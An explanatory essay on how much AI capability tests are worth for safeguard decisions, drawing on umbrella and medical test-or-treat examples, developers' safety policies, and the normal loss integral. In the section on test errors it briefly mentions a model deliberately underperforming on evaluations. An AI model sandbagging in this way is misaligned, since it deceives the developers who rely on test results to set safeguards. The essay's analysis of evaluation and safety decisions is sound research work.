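# Why the value of information from AI capability tests peaks near decision thresholds

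## Capability tests, safeguard decisions and what information is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning something before choosing. AI companies now face such a choice with every major model. They run capability tests, which measure whether, or how well, a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. They then decide whether to add a safeguard, a costly protection that lowers the harm the model could do. Good tests are slow and expensive, so companies need to choose which ones to run. According to decision theory, a test is worth most for guiding this decision when the company's current beliefs make adding the safeguard and leaving it out look equally good, and it may be worth nothing when those beliefs already strongly favor one option.

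The analysis dates from the 1960s. Raiffa and Schlaifer gave a chapter to opportunity loss and the value of information in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and in 1966 the Stanford professor Ronald Howard described the subject under the name "information value theory". *The Value of Information in War*, a popular essay, credits Howard with inventing it, which somewhat overstates his role given the earlier book.

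### What developers test, and what protection costs

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by an industry body of leading AI developers, describes three common kinds of assessment. The quickest compares a new model with an older one on standard question sets. If the new model scores consistently lower than one that its developer already judged safe to release, the developer can stop testing there. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts regard as the obstacle to an attack. The most demanding kind simulates an attack: novices work through a stand-in for its main steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds. Automated question sets often give a poor picture of what a model can do, while trials with people take much longer but come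 closer to the real danger.

All of these tests can err. A model may look weaker than it is because it refuses to answer or deliberately underperforms, or stronger because its training data included the test questions. A test's sensitivity is the chance that it flags a dangerous model, and its specificity is the chance that it clears a harmless one.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's list of safeguards, which includes training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, allowing access only to vetted users, and protecting the model from theft. Anthropic (2026) describes classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen users' inputs and the main model's answers and block dangerous exchanges as they happen.

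Developers would put such protections on every model, without testing first, if doing so didn't take substantial computing power and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. While strengthening its defences that summer, OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Delay can be a greater loss than the computing power because it postpones a model's benefits. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace.

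AI companies' published safety policies link capability tests to safeguards. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. They center on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels, a "High" capability that could amplify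 existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" one that could open unprecedented routes. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the Critical level the same requirement also applies to development.

No test directly measures a sentence of that sort, so Shah and colleagues map each threshold to a concrete score on a set of tasks. If a model falls short of that score, the result supports the argument that it lacks the ability and needs no special protection. The developer then bases the safeguard decision on a belief about the model, which is firmer or weaker depending on the quality of the tests.

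### An umbrella and three forecasters

*The Value of Information in War* uses the decision whether to buy an umbrella to explain how beliefs relate to decisions. The day ahead has a 10 percent chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a 500-dollar suit. The 10 percent is the prior, the probability held before any further evidence. An action's expected value is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so going without an umbrella carries an expected loss of 50 dollars. Suppose, to complete the example, that an umbrella costs 20 dollars, protects the suit completely and lasts one day. Buying one is then better by 30 dollars in expectation.

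Suppose a forecaster calls the day "rain" or "dry" before the shop closes, and correctly calls 80 percent of rainy days and 90 percent of dry days. Out of 1,000 such days, 100 are rainy, and the forecaster calls 20 of them "dry" by mistake. The other 900 are dry, and the forecaster calls 810 of them correctly. The forecaster therefore says "dry" on 830 days, and it rains on 20 of them. The posterior, which is the probability held after seeing the result, is a 20 in 830, or 2.4 percent, chance of rain after a "dry" call. Going without the umbrella then costs 12 dollars on average, which is less than the umbrella costs, so the best action changes, which is called a flip.

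A buyer who follows this forecaster purchases 170 umbrellas and loses 20 suits in 1,000 days, an average of 13.40 dollars a day. Without a forecast the best policy costs 20 dollars a day. The difference, 6.60 dollars, is the value of the information. In general, for actions $a$, possible results $x$ and an outcome of worth $u$,

$$\text{value of information} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}(u \mid a, x)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}(u \mid a),$$

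which is the expected outcome when one decides after seeing the result, minus the expected outcome when one decides without it. A forecaster who never erred would be worth 18 dollars, and this value of perfect information is an upper limit on what any real forecast could be worth. A third forecaster, as good as the first on dry days, catches only 60 percent of the rainy ones.

| Forecaster | Chance of rain after "dry" | Expected loss without umbrella | Best action after "dry" | Value of the forecast |
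|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0% | 0 dollars | go without | 18 dollars |
| Catches 80% of rain | 2.4% | 12 dollars | go without | 6.60 dollars |
| Catches 60% of rain | 4.7% | 23.50 dollars | buy | 0 dollars |

The last row matters most for what follows. The forecast is informative, since a "dry" call cuts the chance of rain by more than half, but it is worth nothing to the decision because the buyer purchases an umbrella after either call. Information has value for a decision only if some possible result would change the action. *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) summarises this as "value is decision-change, not truth". *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026), a paper on when a human's judgement improves on a model's own choice, gives the rule an exact form. The value of information equals the loss from keeping the old action after beliefs have changed, averaged over all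 possible results. With the 80 percent forecaster, still buying the umbrella after a "dry" call wastes just under 8 dollars on 83 percent of days, which again gives 6.60 dollars.

An AI test can fail in the same way. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a set of 520 prompts that try to draw harmful answers from a model, and someone who is unsure whether the model misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. If none of the prompts draws a harmful answer, this person should multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. A 10 percent probability would fall to about 8 percent, so the result could change a decision only if the decision threshold lay between those two figures. Kaur's example concerns a model's behaviour and not its abilities, but the arithmetic is the same for a capability test.

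The rule covers only a test's value in guiding a particular action. Developers also run tests to check their assumptions about how an attack would unfold, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and to inform outsiders. A test that has no bearing on the current safeguard may still be worth running for these reasons.

### Two kinds of threshold

In the umbrella example, the tipping point, or decision threshold, is a 4 percent chance of rain, where the expected damage to the suit equals the price of the umbrella. For an AI model, it is the probability at which adding the safeguard and not adding it have equal expected value, so it depends on what the safeguard costs and how much harm it prevents. (Medicine has long used a version with two thresholds, one at each end of the range in which a doctor should test.) A decision threshold is easy to confuse with a capability threshold, which is a level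 of ability written into a policy.

Those quantities can change even if the policy's wording and the model stay the same. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, because risk also depends on how many malicious people would use the model, how able and willing they are, and how well prepared society is. If there are more malicious users, the same model capability leads to more expected harm, so the decision threshold is lower.

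Suppose a developer calls a model "dangerous" if it has crossed the capability threshold in the developer's policy. Releasing a dangerous model without a safeguard would cause the developer a loss of 50 units, and the safeguard costs 1 unit and prevents all of that loss. Using the safeguard and releasing without it have the same expected cost when the chance that the model is dangerous is 2 percent. The available test is right 80 percent of the time for both dangerous and harmless models.

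The developer's newest model scores close to the capability threshold, and the developer's experts put the chance that it has crossed at 50 percent. Even if the test clears the model, that probability falls only to 20 percent, ten times the 2 percent decision threshold, so the developer adds the safeguard either way and the test is worth nothing for this decision. A smaller model scores far below the capability threshold, but the experts give it a 2 percent chance of having crossed, perhaps because the earlier tests missed something. The developer adds the safeguard if a flag raises that probability to about 7.5 percent and leaves it off if a clearance lowers it to about 0.5 percent. Because the result changes the decision, the test is worth about 0.6 units, more than half the cost of the safeguard.

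According to the Frontier Model Forum, how much further testing a model needs depends largely on how close it might be to a capability threshold of concern. A model that appears far below the threshold can go without in-depth assessment, since even a large measurement error would not bring it close. This rule of thumb resembles the decision-theoretic answer, and the two agree when the decision threshold is near even odds. They diverge when a missed danger is far worse than an unneeded safeguard. The Forum partly acknowledges this when it adds that developers may err on the side of assessing too many models, because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running an extra test.

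Companies sometimes act well before they are sure. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls on an upcoming model because the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. "Cannot rule out" is a low standard of belief. It shows roughly where the company's decision threshold lay, which the definition of Critical does not.

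### The claim and its premises

The claim is that a capability test is most valuable when the prior is at the decision threshold, and that its value falls as the prior moves to either side. This can be proved in simple cases, but whether it is good advice for someone with a testing budget depends on four premises.

For the value of information to peak near a threshold, there must be a sharp choice between actions. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) assumes this when it describes test results as feeding a process that "requires clear-cut choices for high-stake decisions". Releasing a model or holding it back is such a choice. Other protections come in degrees, and if a developer can increase monitoring slightly in response to slightly worse results, there may be no single point at which it switches from one action to another.

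The decision must also follow the evidence, which is less certain now than it was under the early policies. Anthropic now separates its plans as a company from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally, since a developer that paused while others went ahead might leave the world less safe. Its risk reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. Weighing benefits against risks is closer to an expected-value calculation than applying a fixed threshold is, but it also means that a test result can move everyone's beliefs across a threshold without changing the action, because of what competitors are doing. The thresholds are also worded loosely enough that people can read the same result as falling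 on either side.

The value of a test is calculated from the developer's prior belief about the model, so that prior has to be trustworthy. The prior is usually a spread of possible capability levels rather than a single probability, and its standard deviation, the prior width, measures how unsure the developer is. A prior is miscalibrated if it is centred in the wrong place, or is too narrow or too wide for what turns out to be true. A developer who is wrongly certain that a model is harmless will calculate that testing it is worth nothing, and will skip the test that could have corrected the mistake.

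Finally, the losses must have a meaningful average. The suit costs 500 dollars, and no storm can make the buyer lose more than that. The harms that concern AI developers, especially pandemics, may be heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme cases dominate the average or even leave it undefined. If the average is undefined, there is no threshold belief at which the two actions are equally good, so the prior cannot be near one.

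## A doctor deciding whether to test, treat or wait

A doctor who suspects a disease can treat at once, wait, or order a test and act on the result. This choice has the same structure as the umbrella problem. Two of the four premises hold reasonably well here, because a doctor usually either gives a treatment or withholds it, and the harm to one patient has a limit. Medical researchers have worked out the mathematics in detail and asked hundreds of doctors what they would do, so medicine is a good place to see how closely people follow the argument.

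### Where treating and waiting break even

Two American physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, published the basic rule in 1975. It assumes that the patient is either sick, with probability $p$, or well, and that no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the two quantities it needs. The net benefit $B$ is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it. The net harm $H$ is how much worse off a well patient is with treatment than without it. Treating gains $B$ with probability $p$ and loses $H$ with probability $1-p$, so the two actions are equally good when $pB = (1-p)H$. Solving for $p$ gives the treatment threshold, which is medicine's name for the decision threshold:

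$$p^* = \frac{H}{B+H} = \frac{1}{1+B/H}.$$

Suppose that a patient with the disease loses 10 units of health if untreated, and that treatment always works but has side effects that take away 1 unit. Treating a sick patient reduces the loss from 10 units to 1, so $B$ is 9. Treating a well patient causes a loss of 1 unit, so $H$ is 1. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. Comparing the average losses gives the same result, since waiting leads to an average loss of $10p$ units and treating to a loss of 1 unit whether or not the patient is sick, and these are equal when $p$ is 10 percent.

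Low thresholds like this are common. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for doctors, notes that the threshold is 50 percent only when treatment harms the well as much as it helps the sick, and that most treatments help more than they harm. For antibiotics against pneumonia caught outside hospital, the primer suggests that the threshold may be below 10 percent. Many physicians say they would start a blood thinner at a 5 to 10 percent chance of a clot in the lungs if the patient were allergic to the dye needed for the definitive test. By contrast, *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* observes that doctors want near certainty before they give chemotherapy for a suspicious lesion in the lung.

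The formula requires $B$ and $H$ to stay the same whatever $p$ is, and Djulbegovic and colleagues show how easily a doctor can break that condition. For example, a patient who has had one blood clot may have another. The doctor is estimating the probability of the same event that the treatment should prevent, and so can count it twice, once as the probability of disease and once as the harm of disease. They avoid this by taking the underlying condition as certain and setting the threshold on the risk of the event. If a drug causes serious bleeding in 2 percent of patients and prevents 80 percent of clots, and a bleed is as bad as a clot, the doctor should treat when the risk of a clot exceeds 0.02/0.8, or 2.5 percent.

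### What certainty would be worth

If the doctor in the 10-unit example has a free test that is always right, the doctor treats only the sick, for an average loss of $p$. When $p$ is below 10 percent, the doctor would otherwise have waited, for an average loss of $10p$, so the test reduces the average loss by $9p$. When $p$ is above 10 percent, the doctor would otherwise have treated, for a loss of 1, so the test reduces the average loss by $1-p$. The value of perfect information therefore rises steeply from zero at $p=0$ to 0.9 at the 10 percent threshold, then falls gradually to zero when the patient is certainly sick.

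The test is most valuable when the probability of disease is 10 percent. The doctor is then fairly confident that the patient is well, yet has no reason to prefer treating or waiting. At 50 percent, the doctor is least sure whether the patient is sick but has no doubt about what to do, because waiting leads to an average loss of 5 units and treating to a loss of 1. Treating everyone would be a mistake half the time, but each mistake would lose only 1 unit, so a perfect test would save only half a unit on average. Uncertainty about the disease and uncertainty about the decision peak at the same probability only when $B$ equals $H$.

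The value of perfect information rises more steeply below the threshold than it falls above it, because the mistake it prevents below the threshold is more serious. That mistake is leaving a sick patient untreated, a loss of 9 units. Each percentage point of probability makes it more likely, so the value rises by 0.09. Above the threshold, the mistake is treating a well patient, a loss of 1 unit. This becomes less likely as $p$ rises, so the value falls by 0.01 per percentage point. In general, the slopes are $B$ and $-H$. A far worse disease would move the peak toward a probability of zero, which matters for catastrophic losses.

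This asymmetry qualifies the advice to test near the threshold. Perfect information is worth 0.45 both when $p$ is 5 percent, which is 5 points below the threshold, and when $p$ is 55 percent, which is 45 points above it. When a missed case is much worse than an unneeded treatment, good tests are worth running across a wide range of probabilities above the threshold but only a narrow range below it.

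### A test that makes mistakes

Real tests miss some sick patients and raise false alarms about some well ones. Suppose the available test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Below the threshold, a doctor who uses it treats after a positive result instead of waiting. That gains 9 units for each sick patient with a positive result and loses 1 for each well patient with one, so the value is

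$$0.8 \times 9p - 0.1 \times (1-p) = 7.3p - 0.1.$$

Above the threshold, the doctor waits after a negative result instead of treating. That saves 1 unit for each well patient with a negative result and loses 9 for each sick patient with one:

$$0.9 \times (1-p) - 0.2 \times 9p = 0.9 - 2.7p.$$

Both expressions equal 0.63 when $p$ is 10 percent, so test errors lower the peak without moving it. Böttcher and Felder show in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* that the peak is always at the treatment threshold, and that its height is proportional to the sensitivity plus the specificity minus one. Here that number is 0.7 and perfect information is worth 0.9, so the test is worth 0.7 times 0.9, or 0.63.

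Errors also make the test worthless for patients far from the threshold. The first expression reaches zero at about a 1.4 percent chance of disease, where a positive result raises the chance to exactly 10 percent. The second reaches zero at about 33 percent, where a negative result lowers the chance to exactly 10 percent. Outside that range, no result can move the probability across the threshold.

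A test also has drawbacks, such as its price, discomfort or the risk of the procedure. If these add up to 0.2 units, the doctor should test only where the information is worth more than 0.2, which narrows the range to between about 4 and 26 percent. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer called the lower end of this range the "testing" threshold and the upper end the "test-treatment" threshold. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the first, treat without testing above the second, and test and follow the result in between. In this example, if the drawbacks added up to more than 0.63 units, there would be no range in which the doctor should test.

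| Chance of disease | Best action without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of the test with errors | The same, after a test cost of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | wait | 0.09 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 5% | wait | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 10% | either | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 20% | treat | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 30% | treat | 0.70 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| 50% | treat | 0.50 | 0 | −0.20 |

False alarms mainly determine the lower limit of the range, and missed cases mainly determine the upper limit. If the test is free, raising its sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.98 moves the upper limit from 33 percent to 83 percent and hardly changes the lower one. Raising the specificity from 0.9 to 0.99 instead cuts the lower limit from 1.4 percent to 0.14 percent and moves the upper one only to about 35 percent. A doctor who already strongly suspects the disease therefore needs a test that rarely misses it, because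 only a reliable negative result could justify withholding treatment.

In the last row of the table, where the starting probability of disease is 50 percent, a positive result raises it to 89 percent and a negative one lowers it to 18 percent. On average, the test shifts belief more from this starting point than from any other, but it doesn't change the decision, because the doctor treats after either result. The primer advises testing when the probability is intermediate and also when it is close to the treatment threshold, but these are the same advice only if the threshold is itself intermediate.

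### Tests that cannot change the treatment

The primer gives a real example of a test that changes the probability of disease without changing the treatment. A man with typical angina (chest pain closely linked to exertion) has about a 90 percent chance of coronary artery disease. An exercise test detects about 70 percent of cases and gives a false alarm in about 15 percent of people without the disease. For this man, an abnormal result raises the probability to 98 percent and a normal one lowers it to 76 percent. Most physicians would begin medical treatment at a probability well below 76 percent, so they would treat him whatever the test showed.

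The result could change that decision only if the treatment threshold lay between 76 and 98 percent. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, that would require treatment to harm a well patient more than three times as much as it helped a sick one. The same test could more easily change the decision for a patient with a 30 percent chance of the disease. An abnormal result raises that chance to 67 percent and a normal one lowers it to 13 percent, and many plausible thresholds lie between those figures.

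*DECIDE-Lab* (2026), a framework for choosing laboratory tests, includes a short proof that a test has no value for a decision it cannot change. If the same action is best after every possible result, the average outcome is the same as if the doctor had taken that action without testing.

The proof applies to a complete plan of testing, which may include a test that could not change the decision by itself. In one of the framework's examples, a patient has a 25 percent chance of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the treatment threshold is 50 percent. A rapid screening test raises the chance to 49 percent if positive and lowers it to 7 percent if negative. Neither result crosses the threshold, so the test would be worth nothing if the doctor had to decide immediately afterwards. But the doctor could follow a positive result with a more specific test, and a second positive would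 raise the chance to 88 percent.

If the two tests err independently, these figures make using both in sequence worth about a fifth more than using the second alone, before counting costs. It also spares 56 percent of patients the second test. Böttcher and Felder warn that test results may be correlated in practice, which would reduce the gain. But a doctor who judged each test separately would reject the screening test and end up with a worse plan.

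### Graded results and too little testing

The two testing thresholds assume that a test returns either a positive or a negative result, with a fixed sensitivity and specificity. Many tests instead return a number, such as the concentration of a protein in the blood, and someone has to choose the cutoff for a positive result. *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (Mungan, 2026) showed that a fixed cutoff makes the range in which testing is worthwhile look too narrow. The best cutoff is lower when disease is more likely before the test, because missed cases then matter more relative to false alarms. If the patient is probably sick, the doctor should count even a mildly raised result as positive.

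To see the effect in this example, suppose that the test's negative results are either borderline or clear. Of sick patients, 16 percent get a borderline result and 4 percent get a clear negative. For well patients, the figures are 25 percent and 65 percent. If the laboratory reports both kinds as "negative", the sensitivity is still 0.8 and the specificity is still 0.9.

If a patient has a 40 percent chance of disease, a report of "negative" lowers it to 13 percent. That is still above the 10 percent treatment threshold, so the doctor treats anyway and the test is worth nothing. If the laboratory reports the grade instead, a clear negative lowers the chance to 4 percent and the doctor can wait. The test is then worth about 0.25 units to this patient, more than its cost of 0.2. Reporting the grade also raises the chance of disease above which the doctor should treat without testing, from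 26 percent to about 45 percent.

Mungan's result is right about the direction of the bias, because a doctor who sees the full score can always ignore the extra detail, so the detail cannot make the test worth less. The size of the bias depends on how much the detail adds. The bias disappears for a test with only two outcomes, and in the example it affects only the upper end once the test has a cost. Most AI capability tests also return scores, but the ability they measure is itself a matter of degree.

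### Where doctors draw the line

Researchers usually find doctors' thresholds with short written cases called vignettes. In *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015) gave 200 clinicians cases of five common conditions and varied the probability of disease at random. The clinicians chose whether to rule the disease out, test for it or diagnose it without testing. In such studies, the threshold is the probability at which half the doctors would switch from one choice to the next. For influenza, American doctors stopped ruling the disease out at 4.5 percent and Swiss doctors at 32 percent. The disease is the same in both countries, so a gap that wide must come from the doctors' values, habits or circumstances.

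Doctors adjust their decisions in the direction the formula predicts. In *How do physicians decide to treat* (2014), Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, three versions of a case of possible clots in the lungs. The probability of disease was 50 percent in every version, and only the benefits and harms of treatment differed. In the base version, 98 percent would treat. When the researchers made the treatment less favorable, which raises the threshold for treating, 39 percent would. In a parallel case about a possible relapse of leukemia, the share fell from 66 to 20 percent.

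The size of the adjustment fits less well. Even in the less favorable version of the clot case, the calculated threshold was below 50 percent, so expected value still favored treatment. But most participants declined it, even though the researchers had explained the threshold rule at the outset. A model that combined expected value with doctors' anticipated regret predicted the answers better. However, that model had the advantage of using each participant's own regret ratings, while the expected-value model used only published benefits and harms.

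The gap between calculated and stated thresholds is larger for tuberculosis. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) found only five studies that had estimated a treatment threshold. Calculations from the benefits and harms of treatment put it at about a 2 to 3 percent probability of disease, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20 to 50 percent. By the formula, a threshold of 2 to 3 percent means that treatment helps a sick patient 32 to 49 times as much as it harms a well one, while a threshold of 50 percent implies that the benefit and harm are equal.

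De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors give more weight to a death they cause by needless treatment than to one they fail to prevent. The evidence for this is mixed. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8 to 11.9 percent, still far below the 52.5 percent they gave by intuition. In a study of 242 in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, including the same factors did not raise the calculated threshold.

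Another study in the review inferred thresholds from vignettes about patients with HIV and found that severity of illness had a large effect. The threshold was 3.4 percent for an unstable hospital patient who might have tuberculosis outside the brain, and about 80 percent for a stable one. A lower threshold makes sense for unstable patients because delay is more dangerous for them. The high threshold for stable patients may also make sense because, if the doctor can treat them later, the relevant benefit is only that of treating now instead of next week.

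Doctors get little help in setting the threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues (2018) report that clinicians have made little use of the threshold model because its results seem implausibly far from normal practice. Guidelines often leave the threshold out. According to *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism*, the major guidelines on preventing blood clots in hospital patients all recommend preventive drugs only for patients at high risk, but none specifies what probability counts as high.

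A doctor with a sensible threshold also needs a sound estimate of the probability of disease, and the vignette studies suggest that many don't have one. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* (De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues, 2020) used questionnaires from 287 general practitioners in Switzerland and the United States to compare their estimates with probabilities from established scoring systems. Only 39 percent of estimates were correct for streptococcal throat infection and 29 percent for appendicitis. Measured against the true probability, the doctors began testing for appendicitis only at 52 percent, a high threshold for a disease that can require urgent surgery. Much of the reason may be that they underestimated the probability, rather than that they were willing to miss cases. For a vignette with a true probability of 47 to 58 percent, all 87 estimates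 were closest to the lowest band, which ran from 0 to 39 percent.

Even so, the doctors' decisions usually agreed with the recommendations. De Alencastro and colleagues conclude that general practitioners must rely partly on something other than an explicit probability, such as clinical judgment of the whole case. The finding is reassuring about patients' care, but less so for anyone who wants to calculate the value of a test. That calculation needs a probability and a threshold, and good decisions do not show that the doctor has either.

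Cai, Ebell and colleagues (2022) studied how doctors respond to a test result in *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*. In the study, 202 clinicians made 570 decisions about a 35-year-old woman who had fallen ill the day before. They could advise rest at home, ask her to come to the office, or start treatment over the phone. They stopped advising rest when the probability of flu reached about 24 percent and started treatment without a visit at about 63 percent. In the earlier study, the thresholds for American doctors were about 5 and 55 percent. An office visit is more trouble than a swab taken during a visit already under way, and under the model a more burdensome test should raise the lower threshold and reduce the upper one. Only the lower threshold moved as predicted, although a visit also provides more information than a swab, which would tend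 to widen the range between the thresholds.

The clinicians then learned the result of a home influenza test and changed just over half of their decisions. The share of patients they asked to come in fell from 41 to 20 percent, while their thresholds hardly moved. This fits the model, in which information changes beliefs but not thresholds. However, the experiment overstates the test's effect, because Cai and colleagues revealed the calculated probability of influenza at the same time. The clinicians' first estimates had been too high 56 percent of the time, so some decisions probably changed because they corrected their priors.

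*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* (Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues, 2017) discusses 90 patients with HIV in Uganda who started tuberculosis treatment. A rapid genetic test was available, but 50 started treatment without it and 22 started despite a negative result. Decroo and colleagues put the probability of tuberculosis before testing at 17 percent. A negative result would lower that to between about 2 and 5 percent, based on the accuracy figures that de Rooij and colleagues give for tests of this type. Treating a patient at that probability is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 20 to 50 percent but fits the calculated threshold of 2 to 3 percent. These doctors may have acted on a lower threshold than doctors elsewhere reported in surveys, or they may have seen signs of illness that made particular patients more likely than average to have the disease.

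Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, examined doctors' real decisions about whom to test for a heart attack. They trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk, then used later health outcomes to judge whether doctors who departed from its predictions had made a mistake or had information the algorithm lacked. Doctors tested many patients at predictably low risk, who gained nothing from it, and failed to test many at predictably high risk. Ordering more or fewer tests across the board would correct one of these errors but worsen the other.

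## One AI model, one capability score and one safeguard

Unlike the doctor's patient, who was either sick or well, an AI model can help with an attack to varying degrees, and the harm from a wrong choice about its safeguard also varies in degree. The value of a test therefore depends on a prior over a whole range of ability, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate.

A developer scores a model's skill at a dangerous task in points, but the model's true score $x$ is unknown. The developer's policy sets the capability threshold $t$ at 50 points, which in this example is also the score at which the safeguard is worth exactly what it costs. Leaving the safeguard off is a mistake if the true score is above 50, and adding it is a mistake if the true score is below 50. In both cases, the loss grows at a rate $k$ of 1 million dollars per point of distance from the threshold. For example,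 the loss is 3 million dollars if the developer leaves the safeguard off a model with a true score of 53 or adds it to a model with a true score of 47.

The developer's prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, which we call the prior width. About two-thirds of the probability lies within one prior width of the mean.

### What a perfect test is worth

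Adding the safeguard gains $k(x-t)$ compared with leaving it off. Because this gain is proportional to $x-t$, its average is $k(m-t)$, which depends only on the prior's mean, $m$. Without a test, the developer should add the safeguard if $m$ is above 50 and leave it off if $m$ is below 50. The prior is therefore at the decision threshold when $m$ equals $t$.

Suppose that $m$ is 47 and $s$ is 3, so the developer plans to leave the safeguard off. A perfect test would change that plan only if the true score turned out to be above 50, and it would then save $k(x-t)$. The value of perfect information is the average saving. If $f(x)$ is the height of the prior at $x$, this is

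$$k\int_t^\infty (x-t)\,f(x)\,dx.$$

The integral becomes simpler if the unit of measurement is the prior width. Let $d = |m-t|/s$ be the distance from the prior mean to the threshold in widths, and let $z = (x-m)/s$ be the distance from the prior mean to the true score. Then $x-t = s(z-d)$, and the value is

$$k\,s\int_d^\infty (z-d)\,\varphi(z)\,dz = k\,s\,L(d), \qquad L(d) = \varphi(d) - d\,[1-\Phi(d)].$$

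The function $\varphi(z) = e^{-z^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ is the height of the standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and width 1, and $\Phi(d)$ is the area under that curve to the left of $d$. The chance that the true score lies on the other side of the threshold from the prior mean, which would make the developer's current choice wrong, is $1-\Phi(d)$. The first term of $L$ is the integral of $z\varphi(z)$ from $d$ to infinity, which equals $\varphi(d)$. By symmetry, the same formula holds when $m$ is above $t$.

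In the example, $d$ is 1 and $L(1)$ is 0.083, so a perfect test is worth 1 million × 3 × 0.083, or about 250,000 dollars. A direct calculation gives the same answer. The true score has a 16 percent chance of being above 50, and when it is, it exceeds 50 by an average of 1.6 points. At 1 million dollars per point, the average saving is 0.16 × 1.6 × 1 million, or about 250,000 dollars.

| Distance from threshold, in prior widths ($d$) | Chance that the current choice is wrong | $L(d)$ | Value compared with the peak |
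|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.399 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.198 | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 21% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.029 | 7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.0085 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.0004 | 0.1% |

The value falls faster than the chance of a mistake because the remaining mistakes are also smaller. The average mistake is 0.8 widths when the prior mean is on the threshold, and less than 0.4 widths when the prior mean is two widths away.

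Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, credits the formula to a 1959 book by Schlaifer. Statisticians call $L$ the unit normal loss integral, and Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, note its use in decision analysis and risk modeling. Health economists use the same formula to decide whether a drug needs another trial. The blog Healthcare Economist, summarising a textbook, lists three things that determine the answer: how far apart the options look now, how uncertain that comparison is, and how much would be lost by choosing wrongly. These correspond to $|m-t|$, $s$ and $k$.

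The peak at the threshold does not depend on the bell shape. Bickel recounts that Mehrez and Stulman proved in 1982 that perfect information is worth most where the two actions look equally good, whatever the shape of the prior. Their proof assumes that losses are proportional to distance from the threshold and that the prior moves along the scale without changing shape. The bell shape determines only how quickly the value falls on either side.

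The peak is at $t$ only if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad per point. Suppose a missed danger is nine times as bad per point as an unneeded safeguard. The developer should then start adding the safeguard when the prior mean is about 0.86 widths below $t$, and a perfect test is worth most there. If $t$ is 50 and the prior is 3 points wide, that mean is about 47.4. The peak moves further below $t$ as the developer becomes less certain. The rest of the example treats the two mistakes as equally bad per point and $t$ as exactly known, although real policies define it loosely.

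### Near the threshold means near in prior widths

Suppose two domains have the same $k$. In the first, the prior mean is on the threshold and the width is 1 point, so a perfect test is worth $0.40k$. In the second, the prior mean is 2 points from the threshold and the width is 3 points, so $d$ is 0.67 and a perfect test is worth $3 \times 0.151k$, or $0.45k$. The second test is worth slightly more, even though its model seems further from the threshold and the developer is fairly confident about what to do. Without the test, the chance of a wrong choice is 50 percent in the first domain and 25 percent in the second, but mistakes in the second would be more than twice as large on average.

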